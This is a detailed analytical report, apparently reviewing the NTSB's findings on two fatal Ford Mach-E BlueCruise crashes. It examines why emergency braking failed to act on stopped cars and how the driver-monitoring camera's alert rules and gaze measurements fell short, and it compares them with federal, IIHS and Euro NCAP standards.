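The missing time is a bigger problem for the cannabis result, which comes only from the police sample. The laboratory found 7 nanograms per milliliter of delta-9-THC, the main psychoactive chemical in cannabis. That level may mean that an occasional user took the drug within the past several hours, but in a frequent user it can remain long after the effects have worn off. Investigators did not know how often she used cannabis, so the result shows that she had used it at some point, but not that it was affecting her when she crashed. Any effect would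 probably have added to that of the alcohol, so the NTSB wrote in its probable cause that her impairment "may have been worsened by cannabis use".

### The evidence for phone use

The main evidence is one photograph the driver camera took two seconds before impact. It shows the driver upright and facing forward, with both eyes open and her forearms resting on the steering wheel. At the edge of the picture, her left hand holds a dark object with a straight bottom and curved edges, her thumb wrapped around the side facing her. Most of the object is out of the frame. The NTSB says it resembles a cell phone and places it at the top of the wheel, between her eyes and the road.

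The gaze data are consistent with the driver watching either the road or a phone. The camera's module logged her as looking at the windshield for all of the last five seconds and rated her attentive with high confidence. But when investigators re-created her position in a similar car, the system also logged a look at a phone as a look at the windshield.

The other evidence is circumstantial. The alert 26 seconds before impact shows that she had recently looked away for at least five seconds, but not what she was looking at. She also did not respond to the Genesis swerving or to the Elantra, although she was facing forward with her eyes open. Using a phone would explain that, but so would a blood alcohol level of 0.14 or more, and the records are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

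Her phone might have settled the question, but the NTSB could not obtain it and the state police could not download its data. The phone company's records show that she was not calling or texting at the time of the crash, but they do not cover most other uses, such as videos or messaging apps. The last call in the records was a five-second call she made at 3:07 a.m., nine minutes before the crash. If she joined the highway where she said she did, she made the call before reaching the highway, because driving the 3.4 miles from there to the crash at her speed takes less than three minutes.

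The NTSB also could not interview her. Its conclusion that she was "likely" using the phone is reasonable, because people seldom hold a phone up in front of them with both arms on the wheel for any other reason. Its claim that she held it there to avoid alerts is weaker. The position did prevent alerts, but it is also a comfortable way to hold a phone, and no evidence shows that she knew how the camera would classify it.

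Her experience with BlueCruise would help show whether she did, but the NTSB's report is inconsistent about it. The report says that investigators found no information on how familiar she was with the system, but later says that a lack of familiarity was not a factor in either crash. The second statement has some support for the San Antonio driver, who had bought his car new and driven it more than 11,000 miles, but none for the Philadelphia driver.

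## Why the cars did not brake

Since neither driver reacted, only ACC or AEB could have slowed the cars. Both systems, like FCW, rely on the front radar, the windshield camera, and software that determines whether the sensors have detected a vehicle in the car's path.

### How radar and camera data are combined

A radar sends out radio waves and picks up their echoes, which works as well in the dark as in daylight. The delay of an echo gives the distance to an object, and the shift in the echo's frequency gives how fast the gap is closing. But a car's radar gives only a rough idea of an object's shape and height above the road, so a steel sign over the lane and a car in the lane can produce similar echoes.

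Radar usually distinguishes vehicles from roadside objects by their speed. If a Ford doing 75 mph comes up behind a car doing 60, the gap to the car closes at 15 mph, while the gap to every sign, barrier and bridge closes at 75. But the gap to a stopped car also closes at 75 mph, so speed doesn't distinguish it from those objects. The NTSB gives overpasses and bridge abutments as examples of objects that cause false detections. Manufacturers may therefore design their systems to delay or withhold emergency braking when only the radar has detected a stationary object.

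A camera has roughly the opposite strengths. Software can recognize the outline of a car in an image, tell it from a sign and work out which lane it is in. But a single camera measures distance and closing speed less directly, from the size of the car's image and how fast it grows. It also needs light, so at night a distant car may be little more than two red dots, and a car without tail lights may not show up at all.

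Combining radar and camera data is called sensor fusion. In a typical system, each sensor's software produces a list of objects with their positions and speeds. When a radar object and a camera object are in the same place, the fusion software merges them into one object, which it tracks over time. It then estimates whether that object is in the car's path and calculates the time to collision by dividing the gap by the closing speed.

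The Mach-E's software also rates its confidence in what it has detected, from 0 to 5. AEB brakes only at 5, while FCW has no confidence threshold.

### Missed hazards and false braking

The designers could have set the AEB threshold lower. The car would then have braked for more real hazards, but also for more signs and bridges. A car that brakes suddenly on a clear highway may be hit from behind.

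Stopped cars are rare, which makes the problem worse. Suppose a car passes 10,000 signs, bridges and barriers for every vehicle stopped in its lane, and its software mistakes one in a thousand of them for a stopped vehicle. Even if it never missed a real emergency, it would brake needlessly ten times for each one. These numbers are invented, but they show why an error rate that sounds low may still be too high. A needless chime does much less harm than needless emergency braking, so designers can let FCW respond to weaker evidence.

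High speed makes the choice harder because the car has to start braking farther away, and Ford told the NTSB that long range brings "a greater probability of an incorrect target selection". Braking distance grows with the square of speed. At a gentle 0.3 g (three-tenths of the acceleration of gravity), a car needs about 225 feet to stop from 45 mph and about 625 feet from 75 mph. To brake that gently from 75 mph, the software would have to identify a stopped car at least 625 feet away.

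This is why Ford restricted ACC above 65 mph. According to the NTSB, ACC does not respond to a stationary vehicle above that speed, even when the sensors have detected it. The restriction does not apply to a car that slowed to a stop while the Ford was following it, because the sensors have registered that car as moving.

The restriction explains why ACC did not slow either car. It was deliberate, and defensible if AEB can be relied on to act later. But a driver would have had trouble learning about it. The owner's manual warns that ACC "is not a crash warning or avoidance system" but does not mention the 65 mph limit. In complaints NHTSA reviewed for its defect inquiry, owners often described ACC's failure to slow for a stopped or slow vehicle as unexpected.

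That left automatic emergency braking (AEB), which has no such limit. AEB can also start braking much later because it brakes much harder. At 1 g, a car needs roughly 200 feet to stop from 75 mph.

### What the Philadelphia sensors registered

The BlueCruise module in the Philadelphia car logged the fusion software's output five times a second. In the table, the distances to the Elantra come from the Ford's recorded speed, and the last two columns come from the module.

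| Seconds before impact | Distance to the Elantra | Vehicle registered ahead | FCW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 209 feet | Moving, 233 feet away | No request |
| 1.8 | 188 feet | Moving, 233 feet away | No request |
| 1.6 to 0.6 | 167 to 63 feet | None | No request |
| 0.4 | 42 feet | Stationary, 49 feet away | No request |
| 0.2 | 21 feet | Stationary, 26 feet away | No request |
| 0 | 0 feet | Stationary, 0 feet away | Alert requested |

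The moving vehicle was probably the Genesis, which had just swerved around the stopped cars. After it left the lane, the module logged no vehicle ahead for six readings in a row, while the Ford traveled more than 100 feet toward the Elantra.

The confidence rating was 0 in every reading before the impact, including those for the Genesis and those with no vehicle. AEB was on because the driver had not turned it off, but the software never sent it a braking request.

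The camera's software never detected a threat, and the module detected nothing blocking the lens. The image the module saved one second before impact shows the Elantra in the Ford's lane, about 100 feet away, with what looks like a person standing beside it. An investigator who knows a car is there can find it in a dark image more easily than software can, but some visual evidence of the car was available to the software before the radar and camera system registered it.

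The NTSB infers from this that the detection at 0.4 seconds came from the radar. The software may then have treated the radar signal as too weak to justify emergency braking because the camera did not support it. The agency considers this the most likely explanation, and it fits how the system works, but the module did not log the radar's raw echoes.

The gap in the data also leaves unclear why the fusion software reported "no vehicle" in the second before that. The software produced that result after sorting the signals, so the radar may have picked up the Elantra earlier and the software may have discarded the echo as a sign or barrier. In that case, the precaution against false alarms delayed the detection itself. Or the sensors may have had too little time to identify the Elantra after the Genesis moved over on a dark curve.

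The confidence threshold hardly mattered by 0.4 seconds before impact, because braking from then on would have reduced the impact speed by only about 7 mph, assuming AEB took 0.2 seconds to reach full force. The software would have had to recognize the Elantra at least a second earlier for braking to make a large difference.

The software also requested the warning too late, at some point in the last 0.2 seconds, when the Ford was at most 21 feet away. The module records requests but not whether the car carried them out, so the driver may not have seen or heard an alert. The request is slightly odd because, according to Ford, FCW responds to radar alone only for moving objects. Either the camera had contributed something by then, or the rule has exceptions.

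A curve and a swerving car may help to explain the late detection in Philadelphia. The San Antonio crash is harder to explain, even though its data are missing. The road was straight and lit, and no car ahead swerved out of the lane to reveal the Honda, so the sensors should have had an unobstructed view of it for as long as the driver did.

Ford's explanation applies to both crashes. Its representatives told the NTSB that they would not expect current radar and camera systems to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake at high speed, in the dark and with nearby vehicles changing course. An owner could not have learned this from the manual, whose information on AEB's speed range and performance in the dark the NTSB calls "somewhat conflicting".

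### What the track tests covered

The NTSB relied on the tests that safety organizations were using when Ford built the cars, and did not test whether a Mach-E could brake for a stopped car at night and at highway speed. The tests came from NHTSA's New Car Assessment Program (NCAP), which produces the US government's ratings; the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund; and Euro NCAP, the European crash-test program. All of them tested how a car responds to a vehicle that is stopped, moving slowly or braking. The table gives the highest speeds at which they drove a car toward a stopped one.

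| Program | System | Highest test speed |
|---|---|---|
| US NCAP | FCW | 45 mph |
| US NCAP | AEB | 25 mph |
| IIHS | AEB | 25 mph |
| Euro NCAP | AEB and FCW | About 50 mph |

The Mach-E did well in all three programs. But a car at 75 mph needs nine times the braking distance it needs at 25 mph, and more than twice what it needs at 50 mph. The ratings gave buyers no information about how the car behaves at the speeds hands-free BlueCruise allows.

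Based on these results, the Board found that AEB and FCW would have been more likely to warn the Philadelphia driver sooner, or to reduce the severity of the crash, if she had been driving at the 45 mph limit. This is plausible, and ACC could also have responded at that speed. But the sensor data make the benefit less certain than the test results suggest. A car braking at 1 g from 45 mph needs about 80 feet to stop, including the time the brakes take to build up, and the Ford's software registered the Elantra at less than 50 feet. If it had done no better at the lower speed, the car would still have hit the Elantra, even with immediate braking. The Mach-E must have recognized the stopped targets in the European tests from farther away, so conditions that night, and not just sensor range, probably delayed the detection.

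Euro NCAP tests ACC separately, and since 2024 its protocols have included cut-outs that reveal a vehicle two or three seconds from collision. This resembles the Philadelphia crash, where the driver may have had as little as 2.3 seconds. But the tests go no faster than 56 mph, and the vehicle that appears is moving. Euro NCAP has not run these tests on a Mach-E.

Newer AEB tests use higher speeds, though still well below those of the crashes. In April 2025 the IIHS published a protocol that raised its test speed to 43 mph. NHTSA updated its own AEB tests in December 2024, to take effect with 2026 models, but later postponed the change by one model year (NHTSA, 2025).

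NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, an announcement of November 24, 2026, provides the most recent evidence on current cars. In preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The results support Ford's claim that the limitation is not unique to the Mach-E, but they can't show how large the problem is because the agency did not give the speeds, the models or the failure rates.

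### The federal standard for emergency braking

When Ford built the two cars, no federal rule required AEB or set minimum performance requirements for it. In May 2024, two months after the Philadelphia crash, NHTSA adopted such a rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127. It covers new passenger cars and light trucks weighing up to 10,000 pounds, and most manufacturers must comply by September 1, 2029.

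The standard requires FCW and AEB on every vehicle. What AEB must do depends on the speed:

- Up to 62 mph, it must avoid touching a vehicle ahead, including a stationary one.
- From 62 to 90 mph, it must activate, but the standard does not say by how much it must reduce the speed of the impact.
- Up to 45 mph, it must also avoid hitting pedestrians.

Both Fords were in the middle range. A car that complied with the standard would have had to brake before hitting the Honda or the Elantra, but it could still have hit either one hard. The NTSB accepts that the benefit above 62 mph is "speculative", so its finding that the standard addresses the circumstances of the two crashes is true in a limited sense. If the Philadelphia driver had kept to 45 mph, a compliant car would have had to stop before reaching the Elantra.

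The NTSB writes that the standard's requirements also apply at night with low-beam headlights, but *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a legal summary by Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), mentions darkness only for pedestrians. Both crashes happened at night. If the tests with a vehicle ahead take place only in daylight, a car with the weakness that Ford described could still pass them.

### Braking from 146 feet

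To illustrate what the standard might achieve at highway speed, the NTSB assumed that a car brakes at 1 g, which a Mach-E can typically manage on a dry, level road, and that the brakes take 0.2 seconds to reach full force. Under these assumptions, a car that can only barely stop in time from 62 mph has to start braking 146 feet from the obstacle.

The figure is easy to reproduce if the brakes do nothing for the first 0.2 seconds and then act at full force. At 62 mph a car travels 90.9 feet per second, and gravity is 32.2 feet per second squared:

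Distance before the brakes act: 90.9 × 0.2 = 18 feet

Braking distance: 90.9² ÷ (2 × 32.2) = 128 feet

Total: 146 feet

Now suppose that the same car is traveling at 74 mph, or 108.5 feet per second, and starts braking at the same distance. It covers 22 feet before the brakes act, which leaves 124 feet:

Impact speed² = 108.5² − (2 × 32.2 × 124) = 3,787

Impact speed = 61.5 feet per second, or 42 mph

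The NTSB gives an impact speed of about 39 mph. It explains how it calculated the distance but not this speed, and the difference probably comes from how the braking force builds up. If the force rises steadily over the 0.2 seconds, the faster car hits at 38 mph. But on that assumption, a car needs only 137 feet to stop from 62 mph, and the faster car would hit at 41 mph if it started braking from that distance. An impact speed of 41 or 42 mph is therefore more consistent with the rest of the example.

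Either result would be a large improvement. The NTSB cites a study of US crash data by Doecke and colleagues, in which the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision was about 76 percent at an impact speed of 74 mph and less than 1 percent at 39 mph. The risk would not be much higher at 3 mph more. The comparison fits San Antonio better than Philadelphia, because a car can easily kill someone on foot at about 40 mph. In Philadelphia, one victim was standing on the road and the other was getting out of his car.

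The example is weak because it assumes that AEB would start braking at 146 feet, which the standard does not require at 74 mph. In Philadelphia, the Ford was about 146 feet from the Elantra 1.4 seconds before impact, and the module was logging no vehicle ahead. To brake at that point, the software would have had to recognize the Elantra a full second earlier than it did, and with the highest confidence.

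### The carmakers' objections and the proposed delay

Carmakers opposed the standard from the start. Harris and colleagues recount that their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, and several manufacturers asked NHTSA in June 2024 to reconsider it. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), issued that November, granted parts of the petitions. It made small changes, which clarified the requirements for warning signals, corrected an error in a pedestrian test and removed some unnecessary wording. It kept the requirement to avoid contact up to 62 mph.

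John Bozzella, the trade group's president, called this "a disastrous decision". He argued that the standard would frustrate drivers, make vehicles more expensive and do little for safety. The frustration he had in mind presumably comes from cars braking without reason, and this concern is partly valid. To stop from 62 mph, AEB must start braking fully about 1.6 seconds before a collision, when the driver may still be about to steer around the obstacle. Unless its sensors improve, a system that has to brake earlier will brake wrongly more often.

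The safety claim is harder to accept. NHTSA projected that the standard would save at least 360 lives a year and prevent more than 24,000 injuries, but these forecasts depend on cars performing as the standard requires. Still, rear-end crashes at highway speed clearly kill people whom earlier braking could save.

Carmakers can also point out that they already install AEB voluntarily. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that the 20 manufacturers in a voluntary program now fit it to nearly all the vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds that they sell in the US. This removes the need to require the equipment, but there is still a case for a performance standard, because both Mach-Es had AEB and did not brake.

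In January 2025 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation asked the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the standard. Three days later the new Trump administration ordered agencies to consider postponing rules that had not yet taken effect. The Department of Transportation asked the court to put the case on hold while the department reviewed the standard, and the court agreed on February 28. According to Harris and colleagues, the department told the court in March 2026 that it was preparing to give manufacturers two more years to comply, and the case was still on hold in April.

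NHTSA published that proposal on November 24, 2026. Most manufacturers would have until September 1, 2031, to comply, and small ones would have another year. The 2029 deadline applies until the agency adopts a final rule, although the headline of NHTSA's announcement uses the word "extends". The proposal is open for comment for 60 days after its official publication. It would also clarify how far test speeds may vary, and add a check that a car can detect a fault in its AEB and alert the driver.

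NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". The agency was more optimistic in 2023, when it cited its own 2020 research as evidence that testing at higher speeds was practicable. The two positions are compatible, since some cars may pass a demanding test long before all cars can pass it reliably. NHTSA is now also asking for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected braking. Those data would help settle the dispute, because tests with real obstacles don't measure how often a car brakes when nothing is there.

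Safety campaigners objected the same day. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), quoted in Perez's *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (2026), called the delay unnecessary and dangerous. The group found the decision especially puzzling because the same department is speeding up the approval of driverless cars, which also rely on automatic braking. But many driverless cars carry laser scanners and more radars and cameras than a Mach-E, so their performance is poor evidence of what an ordinary car's radar and single forward camera can do by 2029.

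## Tests of the camera that watches the driver

The cars did not brake, so only the drivers could have prevented the crashes. In hands-free mode, BlueCruise relies on a camera-based driver monitoring system (DMS) to keep the driver watching the road. The DMS alerted both drivers during the last 30 seconds before each crash, then classified them as attentive for the last five seconds.

### Ford's alert rules

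The DMS software assigns the driver's gaze to one of several zones, including the windshield, the central screen, the instrument panel, the front side windows and the footwells. According to the NTSB, only gaze at the windshield counts as looking at the road. Under Ford's rules, a driver who checks the next lane through a side window is therefore looking away from the road.

If the driver keeps looking off-road, the alerts escalate:

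1. After five continuous seconds, the car shows a message on the instrument panel and sounds a chime. If the driver is already looking at the instrument panel, the message appears alone.
2. If that silent message has no effect, the chime follows three seconds later.
3. If the driver still does not look up, the sound becomes continuous and the car adds a vibration.
4. Finally, the car brakes. It slows to about 6 mph if the lane lines are visible and there is no vehicle ahead, or stops completely if the lines are not visible.

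These rules work well when a driver looks away and does not look back, but poorly when the driver keeps glancing up, because any look at the windshield of at least 0.2 seconds resets the five-second timer. If the driver was looking far from the road, such as at the floor, when the chime sounded, it takes a longer look at the road to reset the timer, but Ford told the NTSB that such cases are unusual.

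Ford's rules therefore limit how long a driver can look away from the road at one time, but not how much of the drive they can spend looking away. The camera can register a 0.2-second look at the road, which is much too short for a person to understand the traffic ahead.

In San Antonio, the driver's 0.4-second looks at the road kept resetting the timer, so it never passed 1.6 seconds in the last five seconds. The camera's module also stores its own assessment of whether the driver is distracted, and it classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

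The camera probably measured his gaze correctly, since it logged every look at the screen. The fault was in the rule for judging attention from those measurements. Each of his three glances at the screen lasted under two seconds, the maximum NHTSA recommends in its 2013 guidelines for designers of in-car devices, so a shorter limit on single glances would not have fixed the problem. Only a system that added the glances together could have identified him as distracted in those five seconds.

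### The NTSB's test with a matching car

The gaze data from the Philadelphia crash may be wrong, because the module logged the driver as looking at the windshield while a photograph showed her holding what was probably a phone. The NTSB tested whether the camera could mistake a look at a phone for a look at the windshield at a Ford facility in Dearborn, Michigan, on November 21, 2024.

Investigators tested the camera in another 2022 Mach-E, which stayed parked. Ford made the DMS behave as if BlueCruise were on and connected a display that showed the camera's live image and the zone it was assigning to the driver's gaze. The investigators adjusted the steering column until the camera's view matched the crash photograph. They then positioned a stand-in driver so that his face, shoulders, forearms and hands matched the photograph too. He was three inches taller than the Philadelphia driver,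 so the match was not exact.

The investigators put markers on the windshield, just inside the lower edge of the windshield zone, and on the dashboard just below it. They had to keep the markers a certain distance from that edge because the camera's estimate of gaze direction can be wrong by up to 4.1 degrees. The edge was 36 inches from the driver's eyes, so the largest error there would be:

36 × tan(4.1°) = 2.6 inches

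They placed the markers 2.6 to 3.0 inches from the edge so that an ordinary measurement error would not put a look in the wrong zone. The stand-in looked at each marker and said "done", and the investigators noted the zone on the display. He did this without a phone, then while holding one in each of two orientations in his line of sight to the road. He also looked at the phone itself.

| Where the driver looked | Number of looks | Zone the system assigned |
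|---|---|---|
| Windshield | 6 | Windshield every time |
| Points inside the car, below the windshield | 7 | Instruments 6 times, alternating between instruments and windshield once |
| Phone in line with the road | 2 | Windshield both times |

The camera could not distinguish a look at the road from a look at an object in the same line of sight, because it estimates the direction of the driver's gaze but not the distance to what the driver is looking at. If an object inside the car is in the same direction as a vehicle hundreds of feet ahead, the software records a look at either one as a look at the windshield.

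The test provides good evidence of this limitation but little evidence of the camera's overall accuracy. It involved one man in a parked car, with one reading for each combination of target and phone position, and the NTSB calls it "a basic examination". It cannot show what the Philadelphia driver was looking at, but it does show that the windshield readings in her car's log are weak evidence that she was watching the road.

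At 500 feet, the 4.1-degree error corresponds to about 36 feet, the width of three highway lanes. Even when the camera correctly detects that a driver is looking through the windshield, it cannot show that the driver is looking at a particular stopped car. No camera reading of this kind can show that the driver has recognized that the car is stopped.

### Euro NCAP's criteria

The NTSB compared Ford's system mainly with Euro NCAP's criteria, which carmakers do not have to meet. *Euro NCAP* (2026), a news item from the European Transport Safety Council, calls the rating voluntary. But the criteria now count for much more in a car's score. Auto Express reports that drowsiness and distraction alerts used to earn two points and that driver monitoring earns up to 25 from 2026.

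The NTSB cites the 2025 version of Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol*. It took effect in January 2026, long after Ford built the two cars, so the comparison shows what a monitoring system can do now, not that Ford ignored a standard. The 2026 version, issued in July, defines distraction the same way.

| | Ford's system in the two cars | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Warning after 3 to 4 seconds |
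| Repeated short looks away | Not added together | Warning after a total of 10 seconds within 30 seconds |
| What ends the count | A 0.2-second look at the road | A look long enough to "fully interpret the road situation" |
| Phone use | Not detected as such | Points for detecting it in listed positions |

The NTSB writes that only a two-second look at the road resets Euro NCAP's count of short glances. Neither version of the protocol gives that figure in its definition. A two-second period appears in a different rule, about how long the car must stay on heightened alert after a distraction ends. The NTSB may have taken the number from there or from another Euro NCAP document. Two seconds is still a reasonable reading of "long enough".

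The evidence is stronger for the limit on single long glances than for the limit on divided attention. In a paper on how Euro NCAP developed its criteria, Palao describes a single long glance as the behavior whose link to crash risk is best understood. Palao writes that dividing attention between the road and something else also raises the risk "at some point", which is a much vaguer basis for choosing 10 seconds in 30.

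Euro NCAP is also more flexible than the NTSB's summary suggests, because a carmaker may propose a different way of detecting repeated glances. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2025) tells the laboratory to follow the carmaker's method when testing this alternative, so two cars with the same score may respond differently to the same series of glances. Much of the evidence comes from a file that the carmaker submits, and the laboratory checks only a sample of the claims in it.

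Euro NCAP also lets a car suppress further distraction warnings until the next journey once the driver has acknowledged one, provided that the car responds to distraction in other ways. A driver who looked away again half an hour later might therefore hear no warning.

As the NTSB notes, Ford's system generally fell short of Euro NCAP's criteria for phone detection, but those criteria have a gap that matters for the Philadelphia crash. When a phone is in front of the windshield, the test excludes the central part of the driver's view. A car might therefore earn full points and still be unable to make the distinction that Ford's camera failed to make in Dearborn.

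### Would those criteria have produced a warning in San Antonio?

A three-second limit on single glances would have helped a little. Ford's last alert came eight seconds before impact, when the car was about 880 feet from the Honda. If the driver had been looking away for five seconds by then, a three-second limit would have triggered the alert 10 seconds before impact, at about 1,100 feet. But 880 feet was already enough for an attentive driver to stop.

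Or he may have been looking at the instrument panel, in which case Ford's chime came after eight seconds. Euro NCAP awards no points for warning a driver who is looking at the instrument panel, because checking it is part of driving. It awards points in that case only if the car makes its collision systems more sensitive.

The limit on accumulated glances is more relevant to his behavior. The records establish only 10 seconds off-road in the last 30, not the 14 to 20 that the NTSB counted, because just one second of the first long glance certainly fell within that period:

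1 + 5 + 4 = 10 seconds

This equals Euro NCAP's threshold, but on these minimum figures the driver would have reached it only 0.2 seconds before impact, at the end of his last look at the screen.

A 30-second period that ends earlier is more useful. Between 34 and 8 seconds before impact, the driver looked away for at least five seconds before each of two alerts, for a total of at least 10 seconds in 26. A system that added that time together would have warned him no later than eight seconds before impact, which is when Ford's own alert came.

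That count is correct only if he never looked at the road long enough to reset it. Up to 16 seconds passed between the alert at 29 seconds and the start of the next long glance, and no record shows where he was looking for most of that time. He could easily have watched the road for two seconds, because he had just heard a chime prompting him to look up, although the road ahead was straight and the car was steering itself. The record has a similar gap of up to three seconds after the later alert.

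The table shows how much these gaps matter, assuming a two-second reset and a driver who looks away for five seconds before each alert, looks up immediately afterward and otherwise watches the road.

| Did he look at the road for at least two seconds? | Off-road time counted | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Not in either gap | 10 seconds by 8 seconds before impact | At the same time as Ford's later alert |
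| Between the alerts, but not after the later one | 9 seconds by impact | None |
| After each alert | 4 seconds by impact | None |

But if he took a second or two to respond to a chime, or glanced at the screen several times between the alerts, a system that added up the time he spent looking away might have warned him well before he could see the Honda. A camera record of the last minute, instead of the last five seconds, would have settled the question. Without one, the NTSB is right to say only that the failure to count repeated glances "may have been a factor".

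A warning would also have had to change what the driver did. Ford's alert at eight seconds got him to look back at the road at some point, since he was alternating between the road and the screen by the final five seconds, but it did not keep his eyes on the road. The strongest argument for a longer reset is that a system with one would not have treated his 0.4-second looks as an adequate response.

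Half of Euro NCAP's points for most kinds of distraction depend on the car's response rather than a warning. Within one second of the driver looking away, FCW or AEB must become sensitive enough to act at least 0.2 seconds earlier than it would for an attentive driver. The San Antonio driver's final glances at the screen all lasted at least a second, so they would have activated this setting. At 74.7 mph, a car travels 22 feet in 0.2 seconds. Acting that much earlier would have helped only if the car's sensors had recognized the Honda, and the module that should have recorded whether they did saved no data.

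In Philadelphia the criteria would probably have made less difference. A three-second limit would have brought the only recorded alert forward by about two seconds, from 26 to 28 seconds before impact. The camera then registered the driver as looking at the road, so there were no repeated glances to count. Detecting her alcohol impairment would have been more useful. Euro NCAP gives up to two of its 25 points for detecting impairment from causes other than fatigue, such as alcohol or drugs, but does not require carmakers to offer this.

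### The IIHS safeguard ratings

American buyers have had a separate assessment since March 12, 2024, nine days after the Philadelphia crash. *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports on 14 systems from nine carmakers. IIHS rated how well the systems kept drivers involved and prevented misuse, not how well they drove. It rated one system acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor.

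To test driver monitoring, engineers covered the camera, obscured the driver's face, and had the driver look down. They also checked whether the system detected when the driver's hands were off the wheel or occupied. The driver held a foam block about the size of a phone to represent one. IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation Test Protocol and Rating Guidelines* (2024) requires three trials of nearly every test, in daylight on straight, flat roads.

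IIHS said Ford's systems came "very close" to meeting all the monitoring requirements. They issued alerts immediately when something covered the lens or the driver's face, but did not detect when the driver's hands were occupied. The NTSB examined a related weakness in Dearborn eight months after the ratings.

The full set of ratings for BlueCruise in the 2021–24 Mach-E comes from the table that IIHS publishes:

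| Category | Rating |
|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | Acceptable |
| Attention reminders | Good |
| Emergency procedures | Marginal |
| Automated lane changes | Good |
| ACC restarting after a stop | Marginal |
| Letting the driver share the steering | Good |
| Keeping other safety features on | Poor |
| **Overall** | **Poor** |

The NTSB writes that the IIHS and Consumer Reports "rated Ford BlueCruise favorably" compared with other manufacturers' systems. This is wrong about the IIHS's overall rating. BlueCruise got the lowest of the four possible ratings, as did 10 other systems, while systems from Lexus, General Motors and Nissan did better.

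The remark is defensible if it refers only to monitoring. No system earned a good rating for driver monitoring, and Ford's two were the only ones rated acceptable. They were also among four rated good for attention reminders. The poor rating for safety features is consistent with one of the NTSB's criticisms, that a driver can use BlueCruise with automatic emergency braking switched off. IIHS gives a good rating only to systems that prevent this.

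In one finding in its synopsis, the NTSB also says that IIHS and Euro NCAP have "more stringent performance testing protocols". For the timing of alerts, this is true of Euro NCAP but not of IIHS. IIHS allows 10 seconds before a combined alert, such as a message with a chime, and Ford's comes after five or eight seconds. IIHS also requires a third kind of alert or an emergency slowdown before 20 seconds, and Ford met that requirement too.

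IIHS runs this test with a driver who looks away continuously. No test in its protocol measures the response to a series of short glances away from the road, so a system with the same rules that failed to identify the San Antonio driver as distracted could earn a good rating. A buyer who consulted the ratings would have learned that BlueCruise had serious weaknesses, but not that it could miss this kind of distraction.

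### European law and American research

According to the NTSB, the European Union has required new vehicle models to have systems that warn distracted drivers since 2024, and all new vehicles since July 2026. The systems must monitor the driver's gaze and work during both manual driving and partial automation. The requirement is strong evidence that the technology is ready for ordinary cars, but it does not show how many crashes the warnings prevent.

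The United States has no equivalent. NHTSA told the NTSB in 2020 that it was researching driver monitoring. In 2022 it listed the technology as a possible addition to its car ratings over the following five to ten years, and the NTSB replied that such systems "are far from novel technologies".

At a July 2025 meeting, NHTSA told NTSB investigators that SAE International had shown little interest in helping to write performance standards but that the agency had enough expertise to write them alone. That November, it presented early results from its research. It is also working toward repeatable tests, which any enforceable standard would need. When the Board voted in March 2026, NHTSA had still not begun to turn this work into a rule.

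The NTSB used a single stand-in driver, but a fair standard would have to cover more people and conditions. Euro NCAP requires a system to work for drivers aged from 16 to 80, for all skin tones, and for eyes that open as little as 6 millimeters. The system must also work in light from bright day to near darkness, and when the driver is wearing clear glasses or a face mask. If the driver is wearing very dark sunglasses, the car only has to tell them that monitoring isn't working. Carmakers must report how often their systems correctly detect each kind of distraction. IIHS tests only in daylight, but both Ford crashes happened at night.

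### The costs of stricter alerts

A lower threshold means more alerts, including some to drivers who are doing nothing wrong. Someone merging into heavy traffic may spend three seconds looking at a mirror and through a side window. Under Ford's zones, a three-second limit would produce a chime just when that driver most needs to concentrate. This is one reason for Euro NCAP to treat glances that are part of driving as a separate category. It awards no points for warnings about glances at mirrors or the instrument panel and rewards more sensitive collision systems instead.

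Measurement errors add to the problem. A camera that mistakes a look at the lower part of the road for a look at the dashboard will interrupt an attentive driver, and more often if the limit is three seconds instead of five. Euro NCAP has its test drivers note every irrelevant alert on public roads, such as a distraction warning while they are watching the road. If it judges that drivers would not accept the system, it can raise this with the carmaker. But the procedure sets no maximum number of false alerts, so a car's score may reflect the distractions its system catches more than how often it is wrong.

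Drivers who find alerts annoying may turn the system off. To make this less likely, Euro NCAP requires monitoring to be on at the start of every journey, and a single quick press of a button must not turn it off. The driver also must not be able to make it less sensitive.

A driver who stops using a system like BlueCruise because of the chimes goes back to steering and controlling the speed, which may make the driver more attentive. Switching off a general distraction warning removes the warning without that possible benefit.

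A camera pointed at the driver's face also raises privacy questions. The Mach-E's camera module saves a few seconds of gaze data and one photograph only when something like a crash or sudden braking occurs. Separately, the NTSB reports that a driver must agree to share data with Ford through its telematics programs to activate BlueCruise for the first time, although the owner can opt out later and keep using BlueCruise.

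Counting glances over 30 seconds would not require Ford to collect more than this. The software would need to keep a running total in the car, but it could delete that data as it went along. It would not have to save or transmit any pictures. Detecting phones is more intrusive, because the camera may need a wider view that includes the driver's hands and lap. Keeping a longer record for investigators is also more intrusive, but they would have needed one to determine how long the San Antonio driver had been looking away.

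## Studies of how people supervise partial automation

The Board found that both Ford drivers had relied too much on BlueCruise. Two crashes are too few to show whether these drivers were unusually careless or whether many people come to rely too much on such a system after enough hours of use. Experiments, recordings of drivers on ordinary roads, and surveys of owners provide better evidence.

### Overreliance, complacency and misuse

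The NTSB cites *Humans and Automation* (1997) for its definition of overreliance. In that paper, Parasuraman and Riley reviewed research on how people work with automated systems and described three ways this work can go wrong. Misuse is their word for overreliance, which can lead to poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is relying on automation too little, for example by ignoring an alarm that has often been false. Abuse occurs when designers or managers automate a task without considering how well a person can do the work that remains.

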